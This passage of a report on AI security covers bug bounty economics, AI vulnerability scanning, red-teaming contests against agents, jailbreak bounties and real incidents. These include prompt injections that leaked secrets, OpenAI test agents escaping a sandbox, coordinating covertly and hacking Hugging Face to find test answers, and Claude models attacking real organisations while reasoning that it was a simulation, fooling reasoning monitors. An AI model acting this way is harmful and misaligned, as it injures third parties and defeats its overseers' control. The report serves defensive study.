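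savings on sorting and bounties > *D* × fall in valid severe reports

Suppose the email assistant's maker saves $40,000 a year and receives three fewer valid severe reports. If a successful attack costs $10,000, the rules have helped even if attackers exploited each of the three unreported flaws once. If an attack costs $100,000, the check can't show whether the rules helped, because a single attack would outweigh the savings but attackers may have found none of the flaws.

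### The assumptions behind the result

Oyama and colleagues chose the base values to match examples in the earlier model, not from data. They changed the values in 13 ways and found a positive threshold every time, so the trade-off is more reliable than the figure of 0.211. It still rests on several assumptions:

- Every report comes from a genuine search and costs the same to check. The model contains no junk reports, although keeping out junk is the purpose of the rules. Including it would make the rules look better.
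- Hunters and attackers look for the same flaws. One study by the RAND Corporation found that less than 1% of flaws had a second discoverer within 90 days, though about 40% did over 14 years. If the two groups mostly find different flaws, losing hunters costs the company less.
- The rules cost attackers nothing. This is nearly true, although an identity check also affects an attacker who has a researcher's account.
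- Attackers have much more to gain. In the base case a successful attack is worth 96 to the attacker, about three times a hunter's combined reward in money and reputation, so attackers win most races. When the researchers lowered this gain until attackers won between 5% and 50% of races, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20.
- The company leaves its bounty alone. A company that resets the bounty whenever the rules change never gains from them in the base case, because it could have reduced the number of hunters itself by paying less.

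The last point assumes that a company can control the flow of reports through its prices, but curl received more reports after it stopped paying. The threshold also depends on the order of decisions, and becomes 0.656 if the company sets its bounty after hunters have decided whether to take part.

Oyama and colleagues prefer a filter that removes bad reports without deterring good hunters, if someone can build one that rarely rejects reports of genuine flaws. GitHub's two-tier programme is a partial substitute because it pays the general public less and gives proven researchers more money and faster answers. However, it is difficult to find new researchers for the higher tier among members of the public, whose rewards have been halved.

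### Flaws by the thousand, and shorter deadlines

The improvement in AI that filled the queues has also let companies find many of their own flaws. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic let organisations that secure critical software use Claude Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking skills. CNA reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 of the total have so far been rated high or critical. The figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher. By comparison, Microsoft's bounties produced 2,531 confirmed reports in a year.

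Findings labelled "verified" can include ordinary bugs and false alarms. In May, a scan of curl with Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team accepted one. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a larger test in November, when Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

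In curl, 91% of the findings identified something that needed fixing, close to the 94% that outside firms confirmed in Anthropic's wider scanning, but curl's maintainers judged only 11% to be vulnerabilities. If the Glasswing total shrank in the same proportion, about 14,000 would remain. That estimate is probably too low, because curl is unusually well tested and its maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

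Similar tools also tend to find the same flaws, and maintainers sometimes receive reports of the same one several days in a row. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the HAProxy software, told colleagues that keeping such flaws secret until a fix is ready has become pointless, since somebody else can publish them the next day. RAND's low figure for 90 days dates from 2017, before AI tools searched for flaws, so the model's assumption that both sides race for the same flaw may be more accurate now.

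Rediscovery is one reason Anthropic will cut its deadline for serious flaws to 30 days in January. The deadline for other flaws will fall from 90 days to 45. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic will contact an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't answered after 15 days, down from 30. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will wait 30 days before releasing full technical details, down from 45. Flaws that attackers are already using will keep their seven-day limit, and Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for systems that are hard to update.

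A shorter deadline protects users only if maintainers can keep pace. The curl team had volunteered for Anthropic's scan, but 13 days after receiving the 45 reports, it had yet to deal with 11 of the defects. Maintainers elsewhere had patched only 12% of the findings Anthropic had reported by early November. Anthropic says it will agree on a workable rate with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. The new deadlines exclude findings that no person has reviewed, including those from the scanning service, and Anthropic hasn't said what deadline applies to them.

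### What is left for paid outsiders

The price of an ordinary report of a code flaw will probably keep falling. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that bounties used to pay for effort and skill, and that companies should offer less now that AI has increased the supply of reports. A company can also scan its own code before release, which lowers *K*, the chance that a severe flaw remains for anyone to find. When Oyama and colleagues reduced *K* from 0.5 to 0.2, the harm from restrictive rules at zero sorting cost fell from 1.177 to 0.288, so a company that scans thoroughly loses less by turning hunters away.

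Hunters can still earn money by finding flaws that scanners miss and by proving that a flaw matters. Stenberg finds that AI tools remain poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability. They report odd combinations of curl's options that nobody is likely to use, and treat any unexpected behaviour as a danger. A person who can show what an attacker would gain from a bug saves the maintainers much of the work that now overwhelms them. Some of these people need to be paid, and Stenberg regrets losing the bounty partly because full-time hunters choose projects that pay. The 81 unpaid discoveries in curl, one of the world's most widely used programs, don't show that a small company would attract the same attention.

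Agents are different because much of the risk lies in how the model behaves. A scanner that reads the email assistant's code can detect that the sending tool accepts any address, but it can't measure how often the model will obey a paragraph hidden in an email. Finding that out requires sending the email, which AI can also do, as the agent swarm that Kurakin and colleagues built showed. The assistant's maker could run a similar attack every night on its own copy, so it would gain little by paying outsiders for one more wording of it.

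But a company can't remove this weakness by scanning before release, as it can a coding error. The chance that some severe hijacking remains is probably close to 1 for an assistant that can send private mail anywhere, and a new model can bring back attacks that the old one resisted. When Oyama and colleagues raised *K* to 0.9, the harm from restrictive rules at zero sorting cost doubled to 2.337, and the threshold rose to 0.266. Their model assumes that the company closes a flaw once someone finds it, which is doubtful for a hijacking. Still, the direction of the change suggests that an agent's maker should be slower to turn hunters away than the maker of a well-scanned program.

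Reports about agents may also be easier to sort. If hunters have to supply a script that repeats the attack and checks the result, the company can run it without anyone reading the report, and nobody has to argue over whether a stolen bank statement counts as a vulnerability. This is close to the filter Oyama and colleagues want, because it rejects invented attacks and takes a competent hunter little effort. It works less well for harm a script can't detect, such as a summary that misleads the user.

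Outsiders are most useful for finding routes that the company's own tests leave out. Tests of Claude's rule against building web addresses out of private data would probably have missed Ayush Paul's trick with links. Reports about unusual combinations are mostly noise in curl's queue, but they matter more for an agent because its users connect it to calendars, shops and other people's MCP servers in ways its maker never tried.

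A sensible programme would therefore pay well for a new attack route and little or nothing for a new wording of a known attack. But as the product improves, a hunter may spend weeks looking for a new route and earn nothing. Google already gives some researchers grants, and for a hardened agent, paying researchers to search may work better than paying only for what they find.

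## Prize competitions that attack agents and their safeguards

The organisers of a prize competition set up the agents, decide in advance what counts as a success and log every attempt. Their results therefore include failed attacks, which a bounty programme's payment records leave out. This lets the organisers calculate the attack success rate for each model. Models are also easier to compare because all the participants attack in the same few weeks and under the same rules.

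### A month of attacks on 22 models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI testing company Gray Swan, lists 19 public contests since September 2024, with over $1 million in prizes. In one of them, almost 2,000 people spent a month in spring 2025 attacking AI agents built on 22 models, for a share of $171,800. The contest's sponsors included the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results.

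The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules and an outcome the rules forbade. One agent was a clerk with access to 100 patients' medical records, and participants had to make it reveal another patient's file. Another sold insulin, and participants had to get it to charge ten times the legal maximum. They could message an agent directly or plant text in the data it read. An AI system judged the entries, and participants could appeal to a human expert.

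Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about one in 29. Every model failed on every kind of behaviour tested. Gray Swan reports success rates between 1.47% and 6.49% for individual models. The prize money came to less than $3 per success, compared with almost $370 per report in the first year of Google's AI bounties. But most of the 62,000 successes were probably variations that a bounty programme would have closed as duplicates.

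Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where indirect injections succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct attacks 4.2%. The combined success rate was 12.7%, far above the 3.4% that the contest's totals imply, so these percentages must count fewer attempts, perhaps only those that participants submitted for judging. The ratio between the two kinds of attack is therefore more informative than either percentage.

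Zou and colleagues also tested whether attacks that beat one model worked on others. Attacks that worked on a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One reusable text, in which the attacker only had to change the harmful request, worked for 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. A company that keeps a backup model for its email assistant may therefore gain little protection if both models come from the same developer.

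The researchers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. A single attack succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and ten attacks were enough for nearly all of them on most models. An attacker who reuses these attacks therefore starts with a higher success rate than the contest's one in 29 attempts.

### Contests on indirect injection

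*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest in which participants had to hijack an agent without alerting its user. In one scenario, which closely resembles the email assistant, a user asks for any urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox. To win, the attacker has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

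Software checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model scored the agent's reply on criteria such as concealment. A contest can therefore count a misleading summary as harm, which is difficult to do with a bounty hunter's script. The passing score for an attack was a judgement based on earlier contests.

Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts. The rate was 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, two smaller models in the same family. It was 4.8% for Kimi K2 and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants succeeded in all 37 of the scenarios that counted against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 13 against Opus 4.5.

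These rates understate how often the agents obeyed the attacker, because attacks that the user could notice did not count as successes. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. About 53% of those also passed the checks on its reply, which gives the published 8.5%.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One successful attack on a strong model can therefore be more useful to a developer than many on a weak one. One participant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

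Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published about its own model, lists rounds up to August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the largest yet, with $300,000 in prizes, ran until 2 November. Gray Swan's newest contest, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia.

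Gray Swan also tests new models with attacks from its contests. The table gives recent results for indirect injection, measured as the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. The July figures come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and the December figures from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

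| Model | Published | Hijacked within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 43.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 | 94.3% |

The two sets of tests may have used different attacks, so a July figure is not directly comparable with a December one.

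### What a success rate can show

Each success proves that an attack exists, so a contest sets a lower bound on what attackers can do. Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call they needed. A stranger writing to the email assistant would have neither advantage. The two bounds are compatible because the lower bound concerns the best attack anyone could find, while the upper bound concerns how often an attack would work in ordinary use.

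Even as an upper bound, the contest's rates are doubtful for a product that anyone can buy. An attacker can open an account with the email assistant, learn which tools it has and practise on their own inbox. The contest also allowed only one message per attack, so nobody could build up a deception over several emails. On the other hand, Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off the filters that some of them run around their models, which made attacks easier. It is unclear whether these differences make the real risk higher or lower than the contest's rates.

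A scenario that nobody beats is weak evidence of safety, just as 1,000 failed emails would be for the email assistant. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios if they spread them evenly. Even if all 324 attempts at a scenario failed, the true success rate could still be 0.9%.

Rankings are more reliable than the rates. Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. The ranking stayed largely the same throughout the contest, and the Claude models were the strongest both in the contest and when the researchers reran the successful attacks. The bottom of the ranking was less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest rate in the contest, but Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier did worse in the reruns.

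A ranking also goes out of date quickly. Google had the weakest model in this contest, but about a year later its Gemini 4 Argon had the best score in Gray Swan's December results. Argon's 2.3% depends on the attacker stopping after 15 attempts. Kurakin and colleagues' team of AI agents, which could try up to 320 times, hijacked the same model in 34 of 100 tasks, though these tasks were different from Gray Swan's.

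Results for several numbers of attempts can also test the formula from the attack tree, which assumes that attempts are independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack beat Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan benchmark. The formula predicts the results for repeated attempts as follows:

| Attempts | Formula | Measured |
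|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but much too pessimistic for a hundred, probably because some scenarios are easy to beat and others resist almost every attack, so further attempts mostly repeat successes in the easy ones. GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same pattern, with attack success rates of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15, where the formula predicts 38%. The 88% chance of theft in the email assistant's attack tree may therefore be too high for an average feature, but too low for one that turns out to be easy to attack.

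### Hours of effort as a measure of resistance

The attack success rate is less useful when a single success would be a disaster. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen users' messages to a model and the model's answers to block help with weapons such as biological and chemical ones. Anthropic has tested these filters by paying people to look for a universal jailbreak and estimating how long they searched.

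*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, a private bounty run with HackerOne. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for getting detailed answers to ten questions, and 183 people took an active part. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered most of the questions in as much detail as an unfiltered model would. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the search (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They based this on usage logs and participants' reported hours, and warn that the reported hours may make the estimate too high.

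Suppose that universal jailbreaks turn up at a steady average rate of one for every *m* hours of searching. The chance of finding none in *H* hours is then

e^(−*H*/*m*)

This falls to 5% when *m* is about a third of *H*. A search of 4,720 hours that finds nothing therefore gives 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak takes at least 1,600 hours on average. With the low estimate of 3,242 hours, the minimum is about 1,100 hours.

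In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a newer version of the filters for a week. It reported that 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes.

The public's success and the invited hunters' failure are compatible with equally strong filters in both rounds. If a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find on average, a 4,720-hour search will find none 28% of the time. The filters in the private round also blocked too many harmless requests to be practical, and Anthropic had loosened them by the time of the public demonstration. The one clear lesson is that a prize left unclaimed after thousands of hours did not show that a later version, which ordinary users could tolerate, had no universal jailbreak.

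*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes filters that need less compute and block fewer harmless requests. Participants again had eight questions, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an unfiltered model's answer. In more than 1,700 hours, nobody obtained answers to all eight that were comparable in detail to the unfiltered model's. By the same calculation, we can be 95% confident only that a jailbreak takes at least about 570 hours. This figure is lower than the first round's because participants searched for less time, so it can't be used to judge which filters are stronger.

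Some people might have joined the bounty only for the free access to Claude, and their ordinary questions would have looked like failed attacks. The total number of queries therefore includes only queries from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time.

Hours are a poor measure of attack effort because people differ so much in skill. A total of 1,600 hours might represent skilled work by experts or mostly wasted time by beginners. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. According to Kahn, the best participant in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. A model may therefore survive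 a contest partly because the best attackers did not take part.

Money may be a better unit now that software can search for jailbreaks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes an automated search that combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques, partly at random and partly with expert guidance. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI takes to mean that one would cost more than $14,200. By the calculation above, spending $14,200 without success gives 95% confidence only that the average cost is more than about $4,700. This lower bound applies only to attackers who use techniques that are already public.

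### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has offered prizes for universal jailbreaks on biological threats since July 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered a prize for a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can take actions, to answer ten questions. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the challenge two months later for a new model, and the round for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 cut the number of questions to five.

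When OpenAI made the programme permanent in July 2026, it did not report how many people had taken part in the earlier rounds, how long they had searched or whether anyone had won. Participants can't disclose this because of their non-disclosure agreement. The only hint about a winner is that OpenAI doubled the reward for GPT-5.5 while that round was still open. It had promised the reward only to the first person to succeed, so perhaps nobody had won it yet, but OpenAI may also have decided to pay for further successes.

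This secrecy keeps outsiders from learning most of what they could from a contest. OpenAI could publish the number of hours and successes for each model without revealing any prompts, as Anthropic has done.

### From simulated tools to live products

Every agent in Gray Swan's two analysed contests worked in an artificial setting. In some scenarios, a language model made up the tools' responses. The coding scenarios were the most realistic, because the organisers built them from real software projects and records of real coding sessions. Attacks succeeded least often there, at 2.5%, compared with 4.8% in scenarios with other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the realistic material may have resembled what the models saw in safety training. If so, contests with invented tools may exaggerate the risk, although the coding attacks also had different goals.

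Some evidence suggests that attacks developed in simulation work on live products. OpenAI has trained an AI system called GPT-Red to find prompt injections. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that the system practised in simulation before attacking a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of one item to $0.50, list an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. The test covered only one vending machine, but it showed how an agent in actual use responded to the attacks.

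Gray Swan's $300,000 contest tried to close part of the gap. *Beam Model Technical Report* says that participants attacked production harnesses, the software around a model in a finished product. The environments were still simulated, which prevented real damage. A realistic harness probably reveals more about a company's permission prompts and recipient lists, but it can't reproduce a user's years of old mail or an unusual combination of connected tools.

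Contests also leave out whole classes of flaw. They don't award prizes for showing that an agent forgets its user's instruction, and they can't reveal a faulty login check on the agent's server, because the simulated version has no such server.

### Whether later models improved

Gray Swan gives participating developers the attacks on their own models and gives the British and American government institutes the full set. CAISI, the American institute, says in its post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security tests. Models have clearly become harder to hijack, but it is less clear how much the contests contributed.

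When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had not been in the contest, and Google may have made it more robust without using the attacks. The improvement at Anthropic looks larger. Attacks succeeded 33.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 within ten attempts and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 within 15, but the tests may have differed.

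OpenAI has published the most about how attacks feed into training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company built the system because its existing red teaming could not keep pace with its models. On a copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human participants succeeded in only a small share. OpenAI has trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks since GPT-5.3. Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and now succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks were also the most successful strategy among the contest's participants.

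These gains are largest on attacks like those in the training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and that it fails a sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark. But in the July figures for indirect injection, GPT-5.6 Sol was hijacked within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, almost the same as GPT-5.5 at 20.8%. The comparison does not show that the training failed, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 on earlier GPT-Red attacks, but it suggests that the latest gains on OpenAI's own tests did not carry over to outside tests.

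A developer could measure the value of a contest directly by training two copies of a model, one with the winning attacks and one without, and having new participants attack both without knowing which is which. The difference in their success rates would show how much training on the winning attacks had improved the model's resistance. Neither Gray Swan's contests nor Anthropic's bounties included such a comparison.

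## Incidents involving deployed and tested agents

Contests take place in simulated environments, whereas incident reports describe flaws in real products, as well as tests that reached real systems by mistake. Each incident raises two questions: whether an ordinary threat model would have listed the path that led to it, and whether a bug bounty would have paid someone to find that path. Almost any path looks obvious in hindsight, so a fairer way to answer the first question is to check whether something had already pointed to the path, such as a standard checklist, a known attack on a similar product or the company's own documents.

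### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft that a stranger could steal a company's data by sending an employee one email. The flaw, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak, was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions by searching the user's mail and documents and adding what it finds to the model's prompt. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that an attacker could extract any data in that prompt without needing the user to do anything specific. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Microsoft said no attacker had used it.

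Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, recognised a pattern from a dozen other products, in which hostile text gets the assistant to put private data into a link to the attacker's server. The attack tree for the email assistant includes the same attack, so a team that knew of the earlier cases could have listed EchoLeak before Aim Labs found it. Microsoft may have listed it but relied on defences that Aim Labs got past, in which case the company needed better tests rather than a longer list of threats. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the threat model.

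Microsoft would probably pay for such a flaw today and rate it as critical, because the victim has to do nothing.

### One attack on three coding agents

Developers connect coding agents to GitHub, a site where many developers store their software, so that the agents can review proposed changes and answer bug reports. On many projects, anyone can submit a change or a report. The security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, put an instruction in the title of a proposed change. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review then posted its API key, the password that identifies a customer to Anthropic's service, as a comment. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* also reports that the same kind of attack worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

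Each agent read text from strangers, had access to a secret and could post where the stranger would see it, which is the lethal trifecta again. According to the headline of OODAloop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, one vendor had predicted the attack in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. GitHub had added three layers of protection against the theft of secrets, including a scanner and a network firewall. Guan says he got past all three, in an account that ThreatCluster reposted.

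The case is weak evidence against threat modelling as a way of finding dangers, because GitHub, at least, had evidently anticipated the theft. Its protections made the attack harder but left the secret within the agent's reach. Keeping the secret away from any agent that reads text from strangers would have blocked this route of attack.

Logan Kelly, on the blog of the vendor Waxell, cites The Register's report that Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid Guan bounties. Guan says Google paid $1,337. That is far below the maximum Google's AI programme advertises for data theft, though the two amounts may be for different kinds of report.

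### Three flaws in Claude

In March 2026 the firm Oasis Security described three flaws in Anthropic's Claude that an attacker could combine. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* explains each one. A link could open a new chat with hidden instructions already in the message box. Claude's sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs code, blocked connections to outside servers but allowed them to Anthropic's own service, where an attacker can also have an account. A web address on Anthropic's site forwarded visitors to any other site, so a malicious advertisement could look genuine. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* notes that the attack needed no connected tools and worked in a default session.

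The second flaw is a weakness of any list of permitted recipients. The one permitted destination was a service that anyone can join, including attackers. A reviewer checking each part separately could have approved the sandbox, since it blocked outside servers as intended. Asking who else can receive data at the permitted address would have exposed the problem.

When Luz (2026) published the technical details in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, Anthropic had fixed the flaw that allowed hidden instructions and was still working on the other two. A later report by Oasis Security showed why the order of repairs matters. Its researchers delivered hostile instructions another way, through a link that opens Claude's desktop program, and then uploaded a private conversation to the attacker's account by the same method as before, which the first fix had not blocked. This time the victim didn't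 have to press send.

Anthropic's public bounty may not cover the whole attack. The forwarding address and the upload route probably count as flaws in code or infrastructure, but the hidden instructions might count as model content, which is out of scope. Oasis reported its findings through Anthropic's disclosure programme, and TechRadar's article mentions no reward.

### Faulty checks in MCP software

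Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP. A flaw in a server that lets AI assistants manage Amazon cloud accounts allowed the researchers to bypass certain identity checks and perform unauthorised operations in a test account. Three more, in a tool for working with software repositories, could expose source code and passwords in some set-ups. Another, in the open-source platform Ruflo, could expose private networks.

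Noa Hen, co-founder of Alt Security, told Matthews that the flaws came mainly from how developers had implemented MCP, not from the protocol itself. STRIDE suits flaws like these because its spoofing and elevation of privilege categories directly cover faulty identity checks. A checklist limited to threats against language models might not include them.

After some initial work by hand, the researchers used an AI tool to search for flaws. One of them said the search took three days. The makers of these servers could presumably have run a similar search before release. Fixing the flaws took much longer. By 25 November, all five flaws that Alt Security had made public had fixes, but many of the dozens it had reported privately did not.

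### Payments, dates and warnings to users

| Case | Company learned of it | Fixed | Published | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Unknown |
| Three coding agents | By April 2026 | Unknown | 15 April 2026 | All three companies paid; Google paid $1,337 |
| Claude | By March 2026 | One of three flaws before publication | 18 March 2026 | Unknown |
| MCP software | By October 2026 for Amazon's server | Five flaws by 25 November 2026 | Amazon's notice 27 October, news report 25 November 2026 | Unknown |

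EchoLeak is the only one of these incidents with a known repair time, which was about four months. Under Anthropic's upcoming 30-day limit, the details could have become public long before Microsoft finished the repair.

Users seem to have been warned about the wrong cases. EchoLeak received a CVE entry, although Microsoft's customers had nothing to install. Guan's findings received none, and Kelly complains that the three companies published no advisories for people still running older versions, who would have had more use for a CVE entry than Copilot's users did. A bounty can thus help a company fix its current version without helping customers who haven't updated. Those customers might never have heard of the problem if Guan had not published his own account.

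Aim Labs, Oasis and Alt Security all work in the security industry, where a widely reported discovery can bring in customers, so they might have looked for these flaws without any prospect of a bounty. The four cases are good evidence that outsiders find serious flaws in agents, but much weaker evidence that bounty payments caused them to look.

### OpenAI's test agents reach Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had attacked or misled the models. OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. It ran them in sandboxes without internet access, but let them install software through an internal service that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used them to get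 online. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

The failed assumption was that the sandbox was isolated. A data-flow diagram would have shown the package service as the one way out, and OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox. The agents' ability is hard to put in a threat model. MATRA requires a rating of the attackers' skill, but nobody could have rated these agents reliably, because the test was meant to find out how skilled they were.

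The agents also cooperated without permission, leaving one another messages in the package service, sharing passwords and dividing up the work. The test itself contributed to this behaviour. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Most agents already had the right answer but kept going because they wrongly thought the grader would also check how they had found it. Threat modellers might have anticipated this by asking what an agent does when its task is impossible, which requires no knowledge of advanced hacking.

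OpenAI had a warning in late May, when one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, and another in early July, when the agents' activity crashed the package service. The security team closed a known route, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, but the leaders of that response did not realise what the messages between agents meant. By 8 July, the day the rebuilt service was ready, agents had found another way out. Three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

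Hugging Face detected the intruder itself and announced the attack on 16 July, before it knew where the attack came from. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containing the damage when the two companies made contact. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to the cause, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement two days later. OpenAI already had software for monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they act, but had not run it on these tests. It later calculated that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

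A bounty programme would not have uncovered this chain of events, because outsiders had no access to the tests. Bounty hunters might have found the flaws in the package service, which another company makes, but not the agents' willingness to exploit them. OpenAI's products are also less dangerous than the incident suggests, because the company had switched off safeguards for the tests. It found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

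### Claude mistakes the internet for a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six runs. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

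The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on, assuming it must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
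- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In July Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, but by 9 September it had changed its mind. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and added evidence that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had been biased towards interpretations of the evidence that let them continue. In a simulated version of the same test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

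This weakens any safeguard that relies on a model's explanation of itself. Anthropic found in tests that new monitors that read models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch the behaviour. The email assistant's makers therefore have another reason to take their log from the application.

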